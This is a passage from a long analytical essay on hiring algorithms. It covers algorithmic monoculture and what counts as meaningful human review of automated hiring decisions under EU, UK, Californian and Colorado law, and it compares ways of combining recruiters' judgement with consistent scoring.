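Monoculture can also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people, on average, if both used their own human evaluators.

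In an invented example with the same structure, two employers have one job each, and three people apply to both. One applicant is excellent and the other two are ordinary. Each employer's recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 80% of the time, second 10% and last 10%. The algorithm ranks her first 86% of the time, second 7% and last 7%.

| How the employers choose | Each employer's chance of hiring her | Chance that either hires her |
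|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 48.5% | 97% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other a recruiter | About 52% with the algorithm, 46% with the recruiter | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 46.5% | 93% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other uses a recruiter, an employer gets 52% with the algorithm and 48.5% with a recruiter. If the other uses the algorithm, it gets 46.5% with the algorithm and 46% with a recruiter. So both adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with 46.5% instead of the 48.5% it would get if both used recruiters.

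This happens because the second employer to hire takes the runner-up from the same ranking. If the algorithm has put the excellent applicant last, as it does 7% of the time, neither employer gets her. With separate recruiters, the first employer misses her 20% of the time, but the second then chooses afresh between her and one ordinary applicant, and gets it wrong only 15% of the time. Both therefore miss her in 3% of cases. Economists call such a result a Braess paradox, after the mathematician who showed that a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

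The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are modest. In one, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, and under others a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also removes the problem. In the invented example, sharing the algorithm is as good as using two recruiters once it puts the excellent applicant first 94% of the time and last 3% of the time.

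Later work suggests that the danger to employers is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a model hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a result that employers who choose freely between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. Losing half the value would be a large loss, but they add that the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

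### Whether the variety has to come from people

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the argument about exclusion. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share a tool. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down the list, so an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another. In the example with ten employers, the 200 people who get ten interviews each cannot all take ten jobs.

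They are right that monoculture need not increase unemployment, but in their model employers work down a full ranking. An employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off and has plenty of applicants above it never reaches the rest. It also matters who goes without a job. If every employer's tool penalises Daniel's stammer, he is likely to be rejected each time, whereas varied tools might leave out different people. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as new qualifications and recent performance. Daniel can add qualifications, but the tool may still penalise his stammer.

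Human recruiters provide variety only if they make different mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents, so an applicant with an accent may face the same prejudice at ten employers that use no software. Recruiters who see the same tool's recommendations may differ even less, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' study mostly copied the bias in the recommendations they were shown.

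Software can supply variety too. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random, for each decision, among several models that are about equally accurate. They imagine 1,000 applicants of whom ten are well qualified. One model identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all ten except Alice. Each model is wrong about one person in 1,000, so an employer that chooses between them at random loses consistency but not accuracy, and neither Juan nor Alice has to be rejected by every employer. Talenteria's fluctuating scores may have given some applicants a second chance in the same way, but by accident, and with no assurance that the higher and lower scores were equally accurate.

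Employers could also share a tool that pools many independent estimates of each candidate. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers that shared the average made the best hires, those with separate estimates did almost as well, and those that shared a single estimate did worst. Pooling therefore addresses Kleinberg and Raghavan's worry about the quality of hires, but not Creel and Hellman's, because every employer still has the same ranking. Pooling the opinions of human managers would also mean asking each of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

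Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to monoculture more compelling, that a shared system may never discover some good candidates. If the first few recruiters who see a profile on LinkedIn scroll past it, the platform may stop showing it, and nobody learns that the person was good. In their simulations of repeated hiring, employers with separate sources of information learned more about who the best candidates were than employers sharing one source. Developers can address this without adding people. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study using data from a Fortune 500 company, in which an algorithm that favoured candidates with more uncertain prospects selected a more diverse group.

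The monoculture argument therefore supports having independent judges, whether human or not. People have an advantage when they can use information the shared tool didn't collect, such as Daniel's explanation of his pauses, and when they form their own view before seeing its score. Suppose nine of the ten employers share a tool that rejects 80% of applicants, while the tenth relies on its own recruiter, who independently rejects 80%. The chance that all ten reject a given applicant falls from 80% to 64%. A second independent employer would reduce it to 51%.

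Applicants get most of this benefit, but an employer that uses its own recruiter instead of the shared tool has to pay that recruiter and, as in the two-employer example, may hire slightly weaker candidates. Employers acting separately may therefore provide less variety among judges than applicants need. Creel and Hellman want the state to prevent any one company's algorithms from dominating hiring in a whole sector, and Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to monitor how widely employers rely on the same vendors.

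## When human involvement counts as real

A recruiter adds an independent judgement only if they assess applicants themselves. A recruiter who approves whatever a shared tool recommends gives rejected applicants no second chance, although the employer can still claim that a human makes its decisions.

Several laws place duties on employers that let software make hiring decisions, but lift those duties when a person takes part. This gives employers a reason to involve a person in name only.

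### Five conditions and three managers

Human involvement is meaningful if the person reviewing a result has the authority, competence, information and time to change it, and acts before it takes effect. A recruiter who can accept any recommendation with a click but needs a director's permission for every override has little authority in practice. Reviewers need to understand the tool as well as the job, for example that a 60% match does not mean a 60% chance of doing the job well. They need information beyond the score, because someone who sees only a number can do little except agree with it. A review after the rejection email has gone out is an appeal, which helps only the applicants who ask for one.

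Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. An expert with full authority and a complete file, for example, cannot properly assess a candidate in two seconds.

Suppose three managers each have a vacancy with 1,000 applicants and a program that scores them. Elena sorts the list by score and shortlists the top ten without opening a file. Farid reads the 100 highest-scoring files and picks ten. Grace reads all 1,000.

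Elena may have complete authority and know the job well, but she uses only the score, and the program would have produced the same shortlist without her. Farid's involvement is real for the 100 applicants whose files he reads and absent for the other 900. Because the answer differs between applicants, it makes little sense to ask whether his hiring process as a whole has meaningful human involvement.

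If Grace's employer allows her one eight-hour day instead of the 50 hours she needs, she will have about 29 seconds per file and will probably rely on the score for most of them. Even with 50 hours, she might follow the scores without noticing, as most participants in Wilson and colleagues' study seem to have done with recommendations while reading real CVs. The five conditions make independent judgement possible but do not guarantee it.

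Employers can learn little about rubber-stamping by counting overrides unless they also know how often the tool is wrong, and few do. A reviewer who changes five of 100 results may have caught every error if the tool was right in 95 cases, but has left at least 25 errors in place if it was right in only 70.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can obtain human intervention, express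 their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer can't avoid it with a token gesture, such as having someone click "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Elena's shortlist doesn't meet this standard, so it counts as solely automated.

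According to the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, because reading them all is not practically possible. An employer with 1,000 applications would find this harder to argue, because reading them would take fifty hours, which is expensive but possible.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the results to lenders. A person who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise people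 could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would be exempt and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to fit a vendor that scores job applicants for employers. When Ada complained about her rejection, the recruiter, the HR manager and the vendor each said somebody else was responsible. Under the judgment, the vendor may have to answer to her directly if its scores largely settle who gets an interview. It is less clear how heavily an employer must rely on a score for this to apply. The German court that referred the case believed that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Many employers rely on scores that heavily to reject people at screening, but much less when they choose among finalists.

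### What the British regulator found

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, a requirement that previously appeared only in guidance. Anyone deciding whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

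The new British rules are also more permissive than the old ones, which restricted automated rejection. Employers may now generally make solely automated decisions if they tell applicants about them and let applicants respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. If a program used what Clara revealed about her cancer treatment, her employer could not normally reject her by software alone unless she explicitly consented.

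Under either version of the law, employers have to know which of their decisions are solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and that these decisions needed more safeguards than seemed to be in place. Some of the employers presumably thought their tools merely supported a human decision, as Farid might if he remembered only the files he had read.

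The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them, so its findings cannot show how common the problem is. Employers willing to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than most. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), these employers tended to use automation early in hiring, when employers reject the most people. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and all 16 committed to acting on its recommendations. It also published draft guidance on automated decisions and took comments until 29 May 2026.

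If an employer involves people meaningfully in a hiring stage, the ICO also expects it to do so for every candidate at that stage. This rules out some well-intentioned arrangements, such as the one at MultiCo, where recruiters let through candidates who had missed the threshold by a point. Only those candidates had a recruiter consider them as well as a score.

Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz propose that a person re-examine a random selection of rejections. This conflicts somewhat with the demand for consistency, because applicants outside the sample get no such chance. The employer could instead use the sample to test the program, correct any faulty rule it finds and rescore all the rejected files. That would treat everyone at the stage alike, although most of them would still get no human reader and would still be entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions.

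### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats human involvement as a matter of product safety. It classes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the duties for such software until 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers who use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

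These articles cover authority and competence well, but neither requires anyone to read a particular application. An overseer who monitors the system's overall results and can switch it off may satisfy them, although that role is closer to a human on the loop than in it. Farid's employer could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make 900 solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The two laws meet different needs, since someone who monitors results across vacancies can spot a pattern that no reader of individual files would see, while Article 22 protects an applicant who does not fit the pattern.

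### California's exit for real reviewers

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect for employers on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review.

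Elena fails this test because she reviews only the output. Grace passes if she has time to read properly, and her employer then has no duties under these rules. If a reviewer fails, the employer must notify applicants beforehand, tell them on request how the technology reached its result, and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

An exception for hiring lets an employer omit the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants would perform, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This resembles Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, since a good enough tool replaces the human reviewer. How well this protects applicants depends on how thoroughly anyone checks that the tool works. Scores as unstable as Talenteria's were in Privacy International's tests would be hard to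 defend.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decisions also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not exempt an employer merely because a person reviews each result, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

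Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a score influenced a manager. The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that address this by shifting the burden of proof. Under the adopted wording, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the law presumes that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision.

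In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut it. Relevant evidence includes the reviewer's independent review of substantial other information, whether they spent the time reasonably necessary for it, and their authority and expertise.

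The rules became stricter during the rulemaking process. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, the presumption applied only if the decision also agreed with the output. The wording that Staney quotes does not include this condition, although a decision that departs from the output still counts as evidence for the employer. The department had also asked for comments on two meanings of a trivial factor. Under the first, an output was trivial only if its effect was trifling. Under the second, it could be trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role. A score that counted for a fifth of a manager's decision would be covered under the first meaning but might not be under the second.

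The table shows how these laws would probably treat the three managers, assuming that the laws otherwise cover their employers and that Grace has enough time.

| | Elena approves the top scores | Farid reads the top 100 | Grace reads every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK law | Solely automated for everyone | Solely automated for the 900 | Not solely automated |
| California | Rules apply to everyone | Rules apply to the 900 | Rules do not apply |
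| Colorado | Law applies to everyone | Law applies to the 900, and presumably to the 100 | Law applies unless the employer rebuts the presumption |

Business groups objected to the presumption before the state adopted it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked the state to narrow the presumption. But the Colorado Department of Law says the statute allows it to create presumptions on this point. The presumption also makes sense because an employer can record how long a recruiter spent on a file and what else the recruiter read, while a rejected applicant has no way of finding out.

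A more serious problem is that the list of evidence rewards disagreement with the software, so an employer that wants to prove its recruiters' independence could encourage them to override it more often, even without good reason. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the managers who most often overruled the job test hired people who left sooner. Records of what a reviewer read and why are better evidence of independence than the number of overrides, and relying on them doesn't encourage worse decisions.

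### A second look after the rejection

When a covered tool contributes to a rejection in Colorado, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct factual errors and ask for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by a trained person who can override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, understand the tool's purpose, limits and main factors, and "not default to the system output". The last requirement is unusual because it covers how the reviewer behaves as well as what the reviewer has been given. Staney adds that AI may not assist in the review.

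This right meets most of the conditions for meaningful involvement, but the review comes after the result, and the employer has 45 days to complete it. If Ada hears about the tool's role on day 30 and asks for a review at once, she may not get the answer until day 75, and somebody else may well have started the job by then. A review that late can still correct her record for the next vacancy. She can also have a wrong date of employment corrected, but the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. She would have to use the review to challenge the prediction that she will soon leave.

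Employers owe the review only where it is commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the potential harm, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff among the relevant factors. An employer that refuses must justify this with specific evidence. An employer with 900 rejected applicants could perhaps show that reviewing all of them would cost too much, but only those who ask are entitled to a review.

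Under Colorado's October draft, an employer that hires from a shortlist produced by a staffing firm's AI tool is responsible for complying with these duties, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The SCHUFA judgment instead extends responsibility to whoever produces the score. An applicant would be best off if both the employer and the vendor were responsible, since the employer can change the decision and the vendor can explain the score.

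It is not yet certain when Colorado will enforce this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and employers have 60 days to correct violations. The AI company xAI is challenging the law, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

### Whether oversight rules make bad tools respectable

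Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the people overseeing algorithms are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They both defer to algorithms and override them when they should not, and explanations or training do not reliably help. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed tools. A government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong.

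Green's argument about governments also applies to an employer that buys a poor screening tool and puts Elena in charge of it. Her presence reassures applicants and may discourage anyone from asking whether the tool predicts performance. Without her, the employer would have to defend the tool on its merits.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that tests of real involvement exist to prevent this. Elena's approval does not count as real involvement under any law in the table. Colorado's law is the strictest, because it still covers the tool, even when the reviewer is conscientious, until the employer produces evidence.

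This reply deals with sham reviewers but not with sincere ones who fail. Most of the tests check what a reviewer has, such as authority and time, but Green presents evidence that people with these advantages still oversee algorithms badly. Grace could pass the Californian test and still follow the scores in almost every case. But Green may be too pessimistic about what people can do. Jobindex's recruiters corrected part of their software's gender imbalance, perhaps because they could search for candidates outside its list. How well people oversee a tool seems to depend considerably on the arrangement, so an employer should have to show that its own arrangement works.

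Part of Green's criticism applies even when reviewers are excellent. Suppose Farid's program includes the video assessment that marks applicants down for long pauses, and Daniel reaches the top 100 despite his stammer. Farid can disregard that part of Daniel's score, but he can't help applicants who stammer and ranked below the top 100. And because he handled Daniel's case well, his employer may see no reason to replace the assessment.

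Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then review the justification before adoption. The second step would be difficult to copy in hiring because no public body approves the software that private employers buy. The first would be easier to copy, by requiring an employer to show that its tool measures something relevant to the job and that its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. California already requires something like the proof of relevance from employers who want an exception from offering an appeal, but not as a condition of using the tool.

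### Where legal and moral duties come apart

An employer can obey all these laws and still treat an applicant badly. British law would generally allow an employer to reject Daniel by software alone, tell him so and offer him a review. A prompt reviewer who can set him a written exercise may give him the assessment he is owed. But if the reviewer just watches the same video and confirms that Daniel paused a lot, the employer may have followed the procedure without ever assessing his ability.

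A law's limits can also be unrelated to what applicants are owed. Californian businesses are exempt from the state's rules if they have annual revenue below about $28 million, hold data on fewer than 100,000 people or households, and earn no more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Lawmakers have reasons to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but Daniel's claim to a fair test is just as strong at a small firm.

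Human involvement that satisfies the law may not provide the value that a particular moral argument seeks to protect, either. The October draft of Colorado's rules allowed employers to use external reviewers. An outside reviewer could give Ada the careful second look she needs but, like a head-hunter, cannot supply the value that Bhargava and Assadi find in choosing one's colleagues.

Ada's claim to reasons also differs from her legal rights when a person makes the decision. If Grace reads Ada's file properly and rejects her, the employer may not owe Ada an explanation under the Californian rules, or under Colorado's if it rebuts the presumption. Yet Ada needs to know why just as much as she would if a program had rejected her.

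## Ways to combine human judgement with consistent selection

The laws on automated decisions favour reviewers with the time, knowledge and authority to change a result, but they don't specify how much a reviewer's opinion should count. An employer that lets managers overrule the algorithm's score whenever they like loses much of the consistency that scoring provides. Other arrangements keep more of that consistency by limiting how far a person can change a result or which applicants a person decides on.

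### A human rating with a fixed weight

Suppose a tool gives applicant A 80 points out of 100 and applicant B 74. Interviewers who have not seen these scores rate A at 60 and B at 80. Before anyone applied, the employer decided that the tool's score would count for 70% of the total and the interviewers' rating for 30%.

| | Tool's score | Interviewers' rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | (0.7 × 80) + (0.3 × 60) = 74 |
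| B | 74 | 80 | (0.7 × 74) + (0.3 × 80) = 75.8 |

B gets the job. The interviewers changed the result, but through a rule that applies to every applicant. The weight also limits their influence, because at these weights they have to rate B more than 14 points above A to make up for B's lower score from the tool. If their rating had a weight below about 0.23, A would have got the job.

In *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) use the term mechanical synthesis for adding an overall human impression to a formula. They report that this generally doesn't improve decisions, but doesn't make them worse either unless the impression gets a high weight. Its main advantage is that managers feel more in control. When one measure is strong and the others are weak, weighting them all equally can give worse predictions than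 using the strong one alone. An employer whose work sample test predicts performance well and whose interview predicts it poorly should therefore not weight them equally.

It also matters whether interviewers see the tool's scores before giving their own ratings. If they had seen the scores first and moved their ratings halfway towards them, they would have given A 70 and B 77, and A would have won by 77 to 74.9. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found a large effect of this kind when people forecast how high-school students had ranked in a maths test. People who saw a statistical model's forecast before making their own ended up about 8 percentiles away from it on average, compared with about 19 for people who didn't see it. It is practical to withhold the tool's results from interviewers. In the *Better Together* experiments, hiring managers interviewed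 candidates without seeing the AI's reports.

The weights can also be misleading if one set of marks varies more than the other. Suppose the tool has picked ten finalists whose scores are within five points of each other, while the interviewers' ratings range over 40 points. The tool's scores can then change the totals by at most 3.5 points and the ratings by up to 12, so the interviewers largely decide the outcome, even though their ratings have a weight of only 0.3. Employers can avoid this by standardising the marks, or rescaling them to have the same spread.

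A fixed weight handles rare but decisive facts badly. If A has applied for a driving job and has just lost her licence, the interviewers can give her zero, but her 56 points from the tool may still put her ahead of a weak applicant who can legally drive. The employer needs a separate rule for such facts. It also needs a human rating for everyone it compares, which is manageable for ten finalists but not for 1,000 applicants.

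### Small adjustments to a score

Many people refuse to rely on a model they cannot change. Dietvorst and colleagues let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them for accuracy. In the first study, 32% chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles. The size of the limit hardly mattered in the second study, where about 70% chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them.

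A third study measured what the adjustments did to accuracy. After a practice round, participants chose a method for ten more forecasts.

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

Small adjustments did not detectably reduce accuracy, but unlimited ones did. Participants picked their own methods, so the table partly reflects differences between people. However, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered the limited option made smaller errors.

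When a manager may adjust each applicant's score up to a fixed limit, they can reverse the order of any two applicants whose scores differ by less than twice that limit. Applicants whose scores are further apart stay in the hiring tool's order. Suppose the tool gives A 80 points and B 74. With a limit of five points, the manager can put B ahead by lowering A to 75 and raising B to 79. With a limit of two, A still leads by 78 to 76.

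Alternatively, managers can choose the formula's weights and then apply it without exceptions. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, compared this with other methods in an experiment with 269 people with hiring experience. Each predicted the performance of 40 applicants from two test scores and an interview rating. Predictions correlated .16 with performance when participants combined the information in their heads, .28 when they adjusted a formula's predictions, and .31 when they chose the formula's weights. Choosing the weights therefore kept most of the accuracy of the prescribed formula, which reached .36 on its own, and still applied the same weights to every applicant.

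The evidence for this ranking is thin, however. *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (2020), by Neumann and colleagues, reports two earlier studies in which students predicted other students' grades. Participants predicted about equally well with all these methods, and always less well than the best formula. None of these experiments gave participants information that the formula lacked, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people have such information. For example, if an applicant scored 12 on a test because their internet connection failed, a five-point adjustment can't correct the score, and the applicant needs to retake the test.

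Given the finding about the size of the limit, an employer might be tempted to persuade its managers to use the tool by letting them adjust scores by two points, knowing that this will rarely affect who gets the job. An applicant with a seriously mistaken score would then have nobody able to correct it.

### Overrides that leave a record

An employer can instead allow full overrides, require a written reason for each, and later check the results. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends recording what the software highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed, any exceptions and overrides, and who made the final decision. The record should start with the choice of tool and its settings. The article argues that employers need this record to explain and defend their decisions. This is a good reason, but the article gives no trial evidence that written reasons improve decisions.

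Reasons are most useful when they state something that another person can check, such as a degree that the tool missed. Research outside hiring suggests that people can catch such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where the software had shown call workers some miscalculated risk scores. The workers' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones. They could compare the score they saw with information from the call and from official records. A recruiter who has only the CV that the tool processed has less information to check the tool's output against.

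Most managers make too few overrides for an employer to judge their skill from the results. If 12 of a manager's 20 overrides turn out well, that is weak evidence of skill, because coin tosses would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. For 60 good results out of 100, that chance falls to about 3%. A manager who hires three people a year will never make 100 overrides, so the employer would have to combine many managers' records and compare the reasons for their overrides. It might find that corrections of misread CVs usually turn out well and overrides based on interview impressions do not, and then allow only the corrections. Until it knows this, bad overrides will continue to harm applicants.

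### Looking again at rejected applicants

All these arrangements help only applicants whose files reach a person. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz propose re-examining a random sample of rejections, both to check the software and to prevent a systematic dehumanisation of hiring. This works much better as a check on the software. If a recruiter reads 5% of the 900 rejected files, that is 45 files, or two and a quarter hours of work. The sample has about a 27% chance of including at least one of the six excellent applicants among the 900, and the other 855 people still have no human reader.

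The sample is more useful as a test of the software. Over 20 similar vacancies, it would include about six excellent applicants, and the recruiter might notice that most of them had gaps in their CVs. If the employer hired some of the people in the sample, it would also learn how well people the tool rejects perform, which its ordinary records cannot show. But this is still a proposal, and there seems to be no published trial of it in hiring.

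A more efficient method is to review the decisions most likely to be wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked decisions by a measure of how strongly bias had affected them. Reviewing the top 5% uncovered 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size. This method only finds harm that the measure can detect. A measure designed to find the effects of sex or race might miss a penalty for long illnesses. An employer could spend most of its review time on the flagged decisions and also check a small random sample for faults that nobody anticipated.

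Review on request lets applicants supply information that neither kind of sample provides, such as Daniel's knowledge that he pauses because he stammers. But it helps only those who ask, and it may come too late. Wang and colleagues' survey included the option of a human evaluation from the outset. This would suit Daniel better than a review after rejection, because he could ask for a written exercise before the video assessment lowers his score. The survey measured preferences, so it cannot show which option leads to better decisions. With either option, the reviewer should assess the applicant before looking at the tool's score, for the same reason as the interviewers of A and B.

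### Free choice among near-equals

Another way to divide the work is to let a formula choose the finalists and people choose freely among them. Meijer and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy only slightly when there are many applicants, because most of the finalists will be good. A stricter version allows free choice only among applicants whom the formula cannot reliably tell apart.

To apply it, the employer needs to know how large a difference in scores must be to matter. In Privacy International's tests, Talenteria's scores for the same CV varied by 1.7 points out of 10, so a manager could conclude very little from a one-point difference between two people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that in university admissions, scores also depend on which model an institution uses, since two models can disagree about the same person. An employer could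 score its finalists several times with several models and treat two people as tied if their order keeps changing.

Ties may be very common when language models score candidates. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, tested nine models on answers to behavioural interview questions. Across 4,600 ratings, the models effectively used only about two points of a five-point scale. A tool that scores this way might separate strong answers from weak ones, but it could hardly rank ten finalists.

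Most hiring software shows recruiters a single ranked list, which hides these ties. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that adds a second table of candidates whose ranking is uncertain and lets recruiters choose how many of them to see. The prototype's designers compared how well two ranking methods handled noisy data. That comparison does not show whether recruiters who use the second table hire better people.

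Letting a manager choose freely among tied applicants loses little accuracy, but it allows prejudice to affect the choice. A manager who slightly prefers people like himself can follow that preference at every tie, and the employer could detect it only by counting his choices over many vacancies. The employer could instead break ties at random, which would remove the prejudice but also the manager's choice.

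### Which person, and at what stage

The ethical arguments for human decision-making call for different people at different points in the process.

| Argument | Person it requires | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing one's colleagues | A future manager or teammate | Final choice |
| Individual judgement | Someone who can listen to the applicant and change the test | Before rejection |
| Answerability | Someone with the authority to correct both the decision and the rule | When an applicant complains |
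| Variety across employers | An independent judge, who may not need to be human | Screening |

Bhargava and Assadi find value in choosing one's colleagues. Letting a manager choose freely among near-equals preserves that value, because the manager makes the choice and passes over nobody who is clearly better. A fixed-weight rating preserves less of it. The people who interviewed A and B influenced the total, but none of them picked B, and B might have won even if one of them had preferred A.

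Individual judgement requires a person to be involved before the software rejects anyone. Applicants who request human review at the outset get this. Random checks provide it only for the applicants sampled, and only if the checks take place before the rejections go out. A person can answer for the decisions without reading files in advance. Software alone can produce variety across employers, and a recruiter adds to it only by looking at applicants whom a shared tool would exclude.

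A single reviewer at the end of the process can satisfy only the first of these arguments. A manager who chooses among ten finalists may care a great deal about whom she will work with, but she never learns that Daniel applied. She can't explain why the program rejected Ada, and if other employers use the same program, she sees the same sort of finalists as they do.

More time would not solve the problem. Even if the manager read all 1,000 files without seeing any scores, she would be judging her own decision if Ada complained. The personal stake that gives her choice its value also makes her a poor judge of whether she treated a stranger fairly. For a similar reason, a manager may want somebody else to decide when a close friend applies.

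Several people can share the review in less time than it would take to read every file. A recruiter could spend five hours on the top 100 files and a little over two on a random 5% of the rejections. If 100 rejected applicants asked for a review, a second person could read their files in another five hours. A named manager would be responsible for correcting any faulty rule the two readers found. The reading would take about 12 hours instead of 50, not counting interviews with finalists. About 760 of the 900 rejected applicants would still have no human reader, but they would benefit from any correction to the rule if the employer then rescored their files.
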